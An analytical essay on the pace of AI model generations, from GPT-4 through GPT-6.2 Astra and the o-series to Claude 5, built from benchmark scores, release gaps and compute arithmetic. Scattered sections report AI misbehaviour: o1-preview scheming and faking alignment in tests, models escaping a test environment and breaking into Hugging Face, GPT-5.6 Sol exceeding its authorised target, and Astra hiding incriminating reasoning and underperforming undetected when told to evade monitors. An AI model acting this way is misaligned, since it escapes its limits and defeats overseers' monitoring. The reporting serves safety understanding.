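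Keeping the same tests throughout creates the opposite problem, because later models have less room to gain points. When Obsolete asked the New Scientist writer Alex Wilkins which benchmarks showed a smaller leap to GPT-5, for its article *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, Wilkins named MMLU and HumanEval. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, GPT-4 had raised the score from 44% to 86%. GPT-5 added only a few points, but no model could have added more than 14. On HumanEval, a coding test, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%. GPT-5 gained fewer points than GPT-4 had, but it cut the failure rate fivefold, from 33% to under 7%, while GPT-4 had cut it threefold, from 100% to 33%.

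METR's time horizon avoids this ceiling, because there is always a longer task to try. At a 50% success rate, METR estimated that GPT-3 could do tasks that take a person nine seconds, GPT-4 about five minutes, and GPT-5 two hours and 17 minutes. Epoch AI puts the two improvements at 36-fold and 25-fold. The second is smaller, but it also took less time. Dividing each interval by the number of doublings gives the pace:

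$$\frac{1{,}020}{\log_2 36} \approx 197 \text{ days per doubling} \qquad \frac{877}{\log_2 25} \approx 189 \text{ days per doubling}$$

The two rates are too close to show a speed-up, especially since the estimates change. Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, for example, now lists the model's time horizon as three hours and 23 minutes. The tasks are also mostly in software, where reinforcement learning has helped a great deal, so the result may not hold for writing or conversation.

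So AI does not appear to have stalled between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI dates a speed-up in its capability index to April 2024, in the middle of the supposed slowdown. The sceptics were right, though, that GPT-5 was only a small improvement on the models people were using that summer. It scored 150 on the index, three points ahead of OpenAI's o3-pro and xAI's Grok 4, both then less than two months old. At roughly five points per doubling of time horizon, that lead corresponds to less than one doubling. Wildeford noted in *GPT-5*, written in launch week, that the model was level with rivals on GPQA and behind Grok 4 on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI.

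GPT-4 faced much weaker competition than GPT-5 did. It led Epoch AI's index for about a year, and no model since has led for much more than three months. Most people who tried GPT-4 in March 2023 were comparing it with GPT-3.5. Those who tried GPT-5 had often been using o3, and only someone who had skipped every release between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would have seen the whole improvement at once.

### The 33-month forecast and the outcome

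Dogesator had forecast that GPT-5 would come out on 28 December 2025, 33.5 months after GPT-4. The forecast was fairly close, as OpenAI released GPT-5 143 days earlier, after 28.8 months. The commenter who expected GPT-5 by the first quarter of 2025 was at least 129 days too early. Anyone who had assumed that intervals would keep doubling would have expected GPT-5 in October 2028.

The forecast's date was more accurate than its reasoning, because OpenAI didn't build the hundredfold scale-up that dogesator expected. It gave the name GPT-5 to a smaller model with more post-training, which it could finish sooner.

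The size of the error also depends on which model OpenAI chose to call GPT-5, even with every release date unchanged. If the company had given the name to o1-preview, as it considered doing with o1, the interval would have been 548 days and the forecast would have missed by 472 days. If GPT-4.5 had been called GPT-5, the interval would have been 716 days and the forecast would have missed by 304 days. Obsolete argued that o3 would have seemed more deserving of the name than the model that got it, which would have made the interval 764 days.

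## The reasoning models o1 and o3

OpenAI considered calling o1 GPT-5 but started a new numbered series instead. The first model in the series, o1-preview, came out on 12 September 2024. OpenAI announced o3 99 days later, on 20 December, and released it on 16 April 2025, 216 days after o1-preview. The series ended in August 2025, when OpenAI merged it into GPT-5.

| Model | Event | Date | Days since o1-preview | ECI score |
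|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | released | 12 September 2024 | – | 135.8 |
| o1 | released in ChatGPT | 5 December 2024 | 84 | 142.7 |
| o3 | announced | 20 December 2024 | 99 | – |
| o3-mini | released | 31 January 2025 | 141 | 141.5 |
| o3 and o4-mini | released | 16 April 2025 | 216 | 147.1 and 146.4 |
| GPT-5 | released | 7 August 2025 | 329 | 150.0 |

The scores come from Epoch AI, and o1's is for the 17 December API version. There was no o2, so the jump from o1 to o3 doesn't represent two generations of progress. OpenAI acknowledged skipping a number when it announced o3, and *Teaching AI to reason*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, explains that a telecoms company already had the name.

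### 99 days or 216

o1-preview was not OpenAI's best model on the day it came out, so the 99-day interval does not show how long OpenAI needed to get from one model to a much better one. In its launch post, OpenAI (2024) also gave test results for "the next update", which became o1. The 99 days are therefore also the time between the first published results for o1 and those for o3. OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023, so the interval is also a poor guide to how long the first one took to develop.

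The o3 that OpenAI released in April was also a different model from the one it showed in December. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, had scored the December version at 76% on its first set of puzzles, and at 88% with far more computing. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed the difference to ARC Prize, saying that the released o3 was tuned for chat and products and couldn't use as much computing per question.

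For the 88% score in the December results, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) now puts the cost at $4,560 per puzzle. Paying a person to do the same work would have cost about $5.

OpenAI demonstrated o3, a better model, 99 days after it released o1-preview, but ordinary customers could not use o3 until 216 days after that release.

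### Why reusing a base model is faster

Reinforcement learning lets a developer improve an existing model without a new pretraining run, which starts from scratch and can take months. The pretrained network has already learned a great deal and can solve some hard problems some of the time, and reinforcement learning trains it to use that knowledge better.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its R1 model with GRPO, a common version of the method. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* explains that the model writes several answers to the same question. Software then checks the answers, which is easy in mathematics, where the final number is right or wrong, and in programming, where the code passes or fails its tests. Training then adjusts the network so that it is more likely to use the kind of reasoning found in the better answers.

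Suppose a base model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight. Training can reinforce the successful attempt, and after many rounds on many problems the model may succeed most of the time. If all eight attempts fail, there is no success to reinforce. The method therefore works best on a base model that is already fairly good.

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that reinforcement learning taught o1 to recognise its mistakes and to try another approach when the first one wasn't working. It also reports that o1 scored higher when it spent longer on each problem. A developer can get this second improvement without retraining the model, but has to pay for the extra computing every time someone asks a question.

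One reasoning model may also help to train the next. The writer gwern, whom Willison (2025) quotes, argued that much of o1's purpose was to produce training data for o3. When o1 eventually reaches a right answer, OpenAI can remove the failed attempts from its working and train the next model on the rest. This was an outsider's inference, but if it is correct, o1 gave OpenAI worked solutions that it didn't have before.

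The reinforcement learning stage can be very short. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* reports that Nvidia used 140,000 H100 chip-hours on this stage for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a model with scores comparable to o1's. That would take less than six days on 1,000 chips. The stage used less than 1% of the computing used to pretrain the original base model. However, Nvidia had first trained the model on data from DeepSeek-R1, which gave it a head start.

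Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much pretraining the method can replace. Epoch AI fitted a curve $f$ that predicts a model's test score from its pretraining compute. It then took a reasoning model's score, $s$, and worked backwards to find how much pretraining an ordinary model would need to match it. Dividing by the compute of the model without reasoning training, $C$, gives the compute-equivalent gain:

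$$\text{CEG} = \frac{f^{-1}(s)}{C}$$

GPT-4o would have needed roughly nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA, while o1's reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute. Across three tests, Epoch AI's estimates of this multiple for early reasoning models centred on about ten.

These estimates are rough because they rest on few models and a guess about which model each reasoning model was built from. They also combine the effect of training with the effect of writing longer answers. Epoch AI found that the two effects contributed about equally for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning made its answers 10 to 20 times longer.

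### How much compute OpenAI added for o3

When it released o3, OpenAI (2025) said it had added "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". It didn't say whether "training compute" included pretraining, but Epoch AI thinks the phrase almost certainly refers to reinforcement learning alone. OpenAI's chart of the increase includes an early version of o1 that had one ten-thousandth of o3's compute and solved about 25% of the problems on the AIME mathematics exam. A model with that little total compute would probably have done very badly on the exam.

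A tenfold increase was affordable because o1's amount was small. OpenAI hasn't published that amount, but DeepSeek-R1, which had similar scores, is the best guide. Epoch AI estimates that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ operations, or 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model, DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* puts the cost at around $1 million, compared with the tens of millions that leading developers often spent on pretraining a model.

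If $P$ is the pretraining compute, the total for a model like R1 is $1.2P$. Making the reinforcement learning ten times larger changes the total by a factor of

$$\frac{P + 10 \times 0.2P}{P + 0.2P} = \frac{3P}{1.2P} = 2.5$$

Scaling up pretraining tenfold instead would multiply total compute by 8.5. If o1's proportions were like R1's, OpenAI could scale up the new method tenfold with far less than the tenfold increase in total compute that it sought for GPT-4.5.

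That advantage disappears quickly. A second tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would take the total from $3P$ to $21P$, a factor of seven. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that if reinforcement learning compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, whereas OpenAI released o3 only 132 days after o1.

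The forecast was about compute. Models could improve faster than compute grew if developers found better data or algorithms, or more slowly if developers ran out of suitable training problems.

### What o3 gained over o1

These were the main results in OpenAI's December 2024 announcement, taken from Willison's *Live blog* (2024). They are now of historical interest because newer models have far surpassed o3.

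| Test | o1-preview | o1 | o3 (December version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 56.7% | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78.3% | 78.0% | 87.7% |
| Codeforces (programming rating) | 1,258 | 1,891 | 2,727 |

The mathematics and science figures for the two older models match those OpenAI had published in September for the most common answer among 64 attempts. With a single attempt at each problem, o1-preview had scored 44.6% on AIME and o1 had scored 74.4%. If o3's 96.7% came from single attempts, the table understates o3's lead.

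ARC-AGI gives a fairer comparison of the released models. The score rose from 25% for o1 to 41% for o3 at the low setting, and from 31% to 53% at medium. ARC Prize couldn't score o3 reliably at its high setting because the model often failed to return an answer. Outside experts who compared the models for OpenAI on difficult real-world tasks found that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1, a much smaller improvement than the gains in test scores.

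### How quickly other developers followed

By the day OpenAI announced o3, three other developers already had similar models, according to Willison: QwQ from Alibaba's Qwen team, a preview of DeepSeek-R1, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The full DeepSeek-R1 came out on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview and 46 days after o1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, followed on 24 February, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scored three points below o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet one point below o1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro two points above it.

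The method probably spread so quickly because each developer already had a good base model to apply it to. DeepSeek released R1 25 days after V3, and R1 scored 6.6 points higher on the index. However, the work took longer than 25 days. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek had already made a version of R1 from an older base model and used that version's output to help train V3.

### Was o1 a new generation?

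OpenAI's launch post gives reasons both for and against counting o1-preview as a new generation. OpenAI called the model "a new level of AI capability" on complex reasoning tasks and said this was why it was "resetting the counter back to 1". But it also planned to keep developing GPT models alongside the new series, and expected GPT-4o to be more capable in many common cases for a while.

A count of base models would probably leave out o1. *Teaching AI to reason* states that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o's base model, while Epoch AI more cautiously calls GPT-4o o1's "likely predecessor". OpenAI has disclosed little about which base models it used. Its account of o3's training, for example, describes reinforcement learning and a diverse mix of data, including public information from the internet.

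Test results published by OpenAI are weak evidence that o1-preview and o1 shared a base model. From o1-preview to o1, the AIME score rose from 42.0% to 79.2%, while the score on SimpleQA, which depends mostly on facts learned in pretraining, only went from 42.4% to 42.6%.

The base model behind o3 is less certain. Epoch AI considers both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 plausible. If it was GPT-4.1, some of the improvement over o1 came from better pretraining rather than reinforcement learning. R1 is better evidence of what reinforcement learning can do, because its base model is known.

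The argument for counting o1 as a generation starts with how differently the reasoning models behave from earlier ones. ARC Prize argued that nobody could have matched o3 by putting more compute into GPT-4. Scores on its puzzles rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, and then the December version of o3 scored 76%. OpenAI had trained that version on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, which weakens the comparison. But the released o3, which OpenAI didn't train directly on the puzzles, still scored 41% to 53%, so most of ARC Prize's argument holds.

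OpenAI hoped to monitor o1's written reasoning for signs of manipulation, which would work only if the reasoning was readable and reflected how the model reached its answers. To avoid distorting the reasoning, OpenAI decided not to train it to follow company policies. It then hid the raw text from users, partly because it didn't want to show them unaligned reasoning.

*OpenAI o1* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) collects early findings from outside testers. METR couldn't confidently put an upper limit on the models' capabilities in the time it had. Apollo Research, a safety lab, found that o1-preview could do simple scheming (covertly pursuing a goal) and sometimes pretended to be aligned during tests. Apollo had prompted it to misbehave, so the findings show what o1-preview could do rather than what it was inclined to do. On one of OpenAI's hardest tests of resistance to users who try to bypass safety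 rules, o1-preview scored 84 out of 100, compared with 22 for GPT-4o.

o1 raised the question of whether long, hidden reasoning could be trusted, and even a thorough study of GPT-4o would have given researchers little evidence about it. This is a good reason to treat o1 as a generation if the purpose is to count chances to learn about alignment. The case for counting o3 is weaker, because OpenAI made it mostly by doing more of what it had done for o1.

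Leaving out the whole o-series would also hide most of the measured progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored 23.8 points higher than GPT-4. About three-quarters of that gain, 18.3 points, came in the 338 days from GPT-4o to o3, compared with 2.6 points between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and 2.9 between o3 and GPT-5. This fits the faster trend among reasoning models that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later found.

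The exact share is uncertain because GPT-4's score could be off by several points. It would probably be smaller on a scale based on creative writing, where Epoch AI found that reasoning models barely improved on ordinary ones.

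## GPT-5 to GPT-6: 13 months and six numbered updates

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 392 days (about 13 months) after GPT-5. In between, it released GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3 Codex, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6. The seven intervals between these releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-6, have a mean and a median of 56 days. Counted the same way, the intervals from GPT-4 to GPT-5 have a mean of 175 days.

| Model | Released | Days since previous | ECI score | New base model? |
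|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – | 150.0 | not disclosed |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 | 149.6 | not disclosed |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 | 153.3 | not disclosed |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | 156.2 | not disclosed |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 | 156.5 | not disclosed |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 | 158.7 | yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 | 161.1 | not disclosed |
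| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 | – | probably |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 | – | not disclosed |

The dates and scores up to GPT-5.6 come from Epoch AI. OpenAI began offering GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT on 12 November, a day before Epoch AI's date. Using the earlier date would make the first two gaps 97 and 29 days.

The gaps between releases did not get shorter over the 13 months. The first three and the last three each total 182 days, and if the long wait for GPT-5.1 is excluded, the gaps grew slightly. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) judged that OpenAI had fallen behind the pace of its rivals by the day of the GPT-6 launch. All the dates in the table from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra are Thursdays, so every gap is a whole number of weeks, which makes the repeated gaps of 28 and 56 days less surprising.

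In August 2025, less than two weeks after GPT-5 came out, Altman said that GPT-6 would arrive faster than GPT-5 had. The wait was 485 days shorter, but any launch before January 2028 would have made his prediction true.

### Which updates belong in the count

GPT-5.3 Codex is the most doubtful entry. Codex is OpenAI's programming tool, and the company's *Model Release Notes* introduce this model as a coding agent, a model that carries out long programming jobs by itself. But there are good reasons to include it. The notes also describe it as the first model to combine the training methods of GPT-5 and the Codex models, and it set a capability record on Epoch AI's index. Leaving it out would merge two gaps into one of 84 days and raise the mean gap from 56 days to 65. Keeping it and adding two earlier coding models, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, would lower the mean to 44 days.

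GPT-5.1 has a weaker claim if capability is the test, because it scored slightly below GPT-5. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't set a record either, as it scored below both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, a version of GPT-5.5 that spends longer on each question. The other four updates did set records, three of them in their Pro versions. Most of the individual steps are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, which is two or three points either way, but the total gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol is clearly larger, at 11 points in 336 days. That is a little under half of the 23.8 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the updates don't yet add up to a new generation if a generation is defined as a step of that size.

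OpenAI also changed its models without changing their numbers, and these changes wouldn't appear in a list of releases. On 10 January 2026, it shortened the time GPT-5.2 spent thinking in ChatGPT because users seemed to prefer faster answers. By mistake, it also reduced thinking time in the "Extended" setting, which people choose when they want more thought. OpenAI didn't restore that setting until 4 February, 25 days later.

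OpenAI also removed old versions from ChatGPT quickly: GPT-5 after 190 days and GPT-5.1 after 118. GPT-5 remained on the API, so outside researchers could still test it, but they could no longer observe how people used it in ChatGPT.

### Which models had a new base

OpenAI has publicly described only one of the six updates, GPT-5.5, as a new base model. In early April 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought of a model code-named Spud "as a new base, as a new pre-train", with perhaps two years of research behind it. OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5 three weeks later.

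If the research took two years, it began well before GPT-5 came out, so the 49 days between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 don't measure how long GPT-5.5 took to make. OpenAI was working on several models at once and releasing each when it was ready.

Brockman's remark implies that the models before GPT-5.5 used an older base, but it doesn't show whether they all used the same one as GPT-5. OpenAI's release notes describe GPT-5.4 as a combination of recent advances in reasoning, coding and longer tasks. Neither those notes nor the two announcements of GPT-5.6 mention pretraining. GPT-5.6 presumably reused Spud, since it came only 77 days after GPT-5.5, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

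GPT-5.5's newly pretrained base didn't produce an unusually large gain. The model scored 2.2 points above GPT-5.4 on Epoch AI's index, while GPT-5.2 had gained 3.7 points over GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 Codex another 2.9. Given the uncertainty in the scores, these gains could all be about the same size, so the scores alone gave no reason to single out GPT-5.5.

Astra very probably has a new base as well, though OpenAI hasn't said so outright. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the launch, mentions diverse datasets and reinforcement learning but gives no size, compute or base model. The better clues are elsewhere:

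- The system card credits part of Astra's improved alignment to the composition of its pretraining data. OpenAI couldn't change that without doing at least some new pretraining.
- Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate data centre in Texas.
- OpenAI's launch text, which 9to5Google's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world's most intelligent and aligned model'* quotes, mentions "big bets" on pretraining.
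- Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's knowledge as running to April 2026, the month OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

None of these is proof, because a developer can continue pretraining an old base on newer text, and "training run" might include reinforcement learning. Still, it would be odd for OpenAI to describe Astra this way if it had only given GPT-5.5 more post-training.

If GPT-5.5 and Astra are the only new base models since GPT-5, the intervals between base models are 259 and 133 days. There could be more new base models, because any of the models whose base is undisclosed might have had its own.

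### Was Astra a new generation?

As late as 1 August 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI still hadn't decided whether to call Astra GPT-6 or give it a GPT-5 series name, such as GPT-5.7. If OpenAI had chosen GPT-5.7, customers would have had the same models, but GPT-5 would still have been the latest whole-number generation in early December 2026, more than 480 days after its release.

At launch, OpenAI subtitled *GPT-6 Astra* "A new generation of intelligence", and Brockman told reporters the model was a "generational leap". Just 69 days earlier, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) had presented that model as "a next-generation model". The same post introduced a naming system in which the number identifies the generation and a name such as Sol identifies the tier. Taken literally, this makes GPT-5.6 a generation too.

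The first outside measurement of GPT-6 Astra showed little improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. It came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and combines many benchmarks into a general score called the Intelligence Index. Willison (2026) reported in *GPT‑6 Astra* on launch day that both models scored 61, five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's own table lists 61.2 for Astra and 60.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol, a point release, had made a larger gain of 4.1 points over GPT-5.5, scoring 58.9 to its 54.8 on a slightly earlier version of the index.

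Individual tests show a much less even picture. These figures are all OpenAI's:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (business tasks) | 12.9% | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| MRCR, 512,000 to 1 million tokens (finding details in very long texts) | 74.0% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research mathematics) | 72.5% | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| BrowseComp (finding information on the web) | 84.4% | 90.4% | 91.5% |
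| LifeSciBench (biology research) | 50.4% | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 93.6% | 94.6% | 96.0% |

Astra made far larger gains than GPT-5.6 Sol on business tasks and very long texts, but GPT-5.6 Sol had already made almost all of the progress on web research and biology. Astra was also better at operating a computer, scoring 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 to GPT-5.6 Sol's 65.7% and taking about 40 minutes per task instead of 75.

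The most dramatic result was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, where OpenAI reported 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score came from OpenAI's own test setup, which lets the model keep its earlier reasoning. Willison pointed out that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup. That is still a very large improvement, but OpenAI's setup accounts for 37 points of the reported score.

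Artificial Analysis then changed its index. On 4 September, the day after the launch, it dropped GPQA Diamond, on which the best models were already close to full marks, and added long office projects and difficult document questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Three days later, it moved to a harder version of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, and added its own version of AutomationBench. Within a week, these revisions turned a tie between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol into a lead of 53 to 47 for Astra, although neither model had changed.

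The new tests probably give the better comparison, and Artificial Analysis had planned the changes as part of a larger revision, so there is no reason to think it was trying to help Astra. But the lead depends on which tests were included. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 19 percentage points on the new Terminal-Bench and by nine on AutomationBench. Astra also gave a wrong answer far less often when it didn't know the right one. On GDPval, a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor but took about half as many steps per task. Even on the revised index, Astra only tied Claude Fable 5.1.

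Astra can fairly be called a generational leap in computer use, but not in most other areas. The case for treating it as a new generation is stronger when counting chances to learn about alignment, because OpenAI could use it to test an earlier fix and also had a new problem to study.

The fix followed an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models it was testing escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI built a test from the incident to see whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. This round of trial and error ended within about two months. A week later, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that seeing no failures doesn't establish reliability. Astra may also have recognised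 some of the tests as tests.

OpenAI found a new problem with monitoring Astra, which had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected.

### Delays before GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready to show customers on 26 June, but at the US government's request it first offered the model to a small group of partners. The Next Web (2026) reported that the government approved access customer by customer, and that no American company had launched a frontier model this way before. The request came two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5. OpenAI complied but objected to making such a process permanent.

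OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone else on 9 July, 13 days after the preview. The preview came 64 days after GPT-5.5, and the general release came 77 days after it. Between the two releases, OpenAI continued testing the model's safeguards with its partners.

OpenAI also released Astra gradually. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reported that OpenAI initially limited it to businesses. OpenAI announced general availability the following week in its second post about the model, *GPT‑6 Astra*. The usual figure of 56 days between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 therefore runs from a general release to a limited one. The gap is 69 days between limited releases and somewhere between 57 and 66 days between general releases. Counting to Astra's general release would add at most ten days to the 392 days between GPT-5 and GPT-6.

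OpenAI also held Astra back for safety reasons, but the length of that delay is harder to establish. An internal version was solving open mathematical problems by 1 August, and Altman had been demonstrating the model to officials in Washington. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing. It then concluded that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety rules, which applies to models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing.

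According to the system card, OpenAI began encrypting copies of the model and monitoring everything it did with software tools. The company also required the model to pass alignment tests before employees could use it widely, and stopped any work with Astra that didn't meet the new rules. In mid-August it paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. TIME reported on 26 August that Astra's release now depended on the new safeguards, and that OpenAI's leaders wouldn't estimate how long the safeguards would delay it.

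If the two-week pause delayed the launch by two weeks, Astra would otherwise have come out on 20 August, 378 days after GPT-5 and 42 days after GPT-5.6. The actual delay could have been shorter, because staff could do other work during the pause, or longer, because the extra tests also took time. OpenAI hadn't announced a launch date to measure the delay against.

These delays are small compared with a 392-day generation but large compared with a 56-day gap between updates. Thirteen days of government-approved access made up a sixth of the wait for GPT-5.6. Estimates of OpenAI's training speed based on the recent gaps should allow for these delays.

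### After GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models, on 22 September. Two days earlier, it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted until 1 October, but OpenAI could still release the two models because it had already finished training them.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra was still its leading model in early December. It came 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, a longer gap than all but two of those between releases from GPT-5 to GPT-6. The pause took up 11 of those days, but OpenAI hasn't said whether the pause delayed the release.

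Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) compares GPT-6.2 Sol with an earlier update, GPT-6.1 Sol. The Astra tier went straight from 6 to 6.2. OpenAI's naming system lets each tier advance on its own schedule, so the numbers no longer form a single sequence. The Sol tier had two updates in the 56 days between 22 September and 17 November, an average of one every 28 days. OpenAI's releases appear to be speeding up if every numbered Sol and Astra model is counted, but slowing down slightly if only its best model is counted.

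OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether GPT-6.2 Astra uses a new base model. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 18 May 2026, about a month later than GPT-6 Astra's. The later cutoff shows that OpenAI added newer text, which it could have done without training a new base model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mostly emphasizes professional work and lower costs.

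Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. GPT-6 Astra had beaten GPT-5.6 Sol by 5.7 points on the same test, so the gain from 6 to 6.2 was almost as large as the gain from 5.6 to 6.

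## Claude 1 to Claude 5

Anthropic released the first Claude on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. Claude reached its fifth generation on 9 June 2026, after intervals of 119, 237, 444 and 383 days, a mean of 296. These intervals count only whole-number versions and date each generation from the launch of its first model.

| Generation | First released | Days since previous | ECI score of best model at launch |
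|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 14 March 2023 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | 11 July 2023 | 119 | 119.5 |
| Claude 3 | 4 March 2024 | 237 | 126.5 |
| Claude 4 | 22 May 2025 | 444 | 143.0 |
| Claude 5 | 9 June 2026 | 383 | 162.5 |

OpenAI released only one new whole-numbered generation, GPT-5, in the same 39 months. But Anthropic's first two new generations, Claude 2 and Claude 3, were spent catching up with GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 on Epoch AI's index, almost exactly what GPT-4 had scored a year earlier. The next two Claude generations brought larger gains, of 16.5 and 19.5 points, though each was still smaller than the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

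The early release dates need some judgement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) announced the model after a few months of closed testing and asked businesses to request access. The public could already use it through Poe, Quora's chat app, so 14 March is a fair date. Claude 2 was easier to access, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases upgraded Claude 2 AI chatbot with improved safety* (2023) reported that anyone in the United States or Britain could use a beta version of the chatbot. If a release counts only when Anthropic itself opens a model to the public, the series starts with Claude 2 and loses the 119-day interval between Claude 1 and Claude 2.

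*Google and Amazon-Backed Anthropic Introduces Claude 3* (Bowden, 2024) reports that Claude 3 launched on 4 March 2024. Epoch AI gives the date as 29 February, probably because the model's identifier contains that date. Using Epoch AI's date would shorten the interval between Claude 2 and Claude 3 from 237 days to 233, and lengthen the interval between Claude 3 and Claude 4 from 444 days to 448.

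The interval from Claude 4 to Claude 5 depends on which model starts the fifth generation. Anthropic first used the number 5 for Fable, a new tier, and its product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes that launch as introducing "our 5th model generation". The interval is 383 days if counted to Fable 5, 404 to Sonnet 5 and 428 to Opus 5. All three are shorter than the 444 days between Claude 3 and Claude 4, though the longest is only 16 days shorter.

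### How a middle tier took the lead

Claude 3 came in three tiers, with Opus the largest, Sonnet in the middle and Haiku the smallest. Anthropic didn't release another Opus for 444 days. In the meantime it improved Sonnet three times.

| Model | Released | Days since previous | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | – | 126.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 108 | 130.0 |
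| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | 22 October 2024 | 124 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 125 | 141.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | 87 | 143.0 and 142.3 |

A newer, smaller model can beat an older, larger one. Claude 3 Opus scored 6.7 points above Claude 3 Sonnet, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 10.2 points above Claude 3 Sonnet, so better training more than made up for the difference in tier. Smaller models are also cheaper to train and run, which gives developers a reason to try new methods on them first.

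Sonnet remained the best Claude model because Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus, which it had promised for "later this year" in the launch post for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Anthropic had released it, Sonnet would probably have gone back to being the second-best Claude within months.

Sonnet is the middle tier of Anthropic's range, but that doesn't mean the model was small. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, about 1.5 times its estimate for GPT-4.

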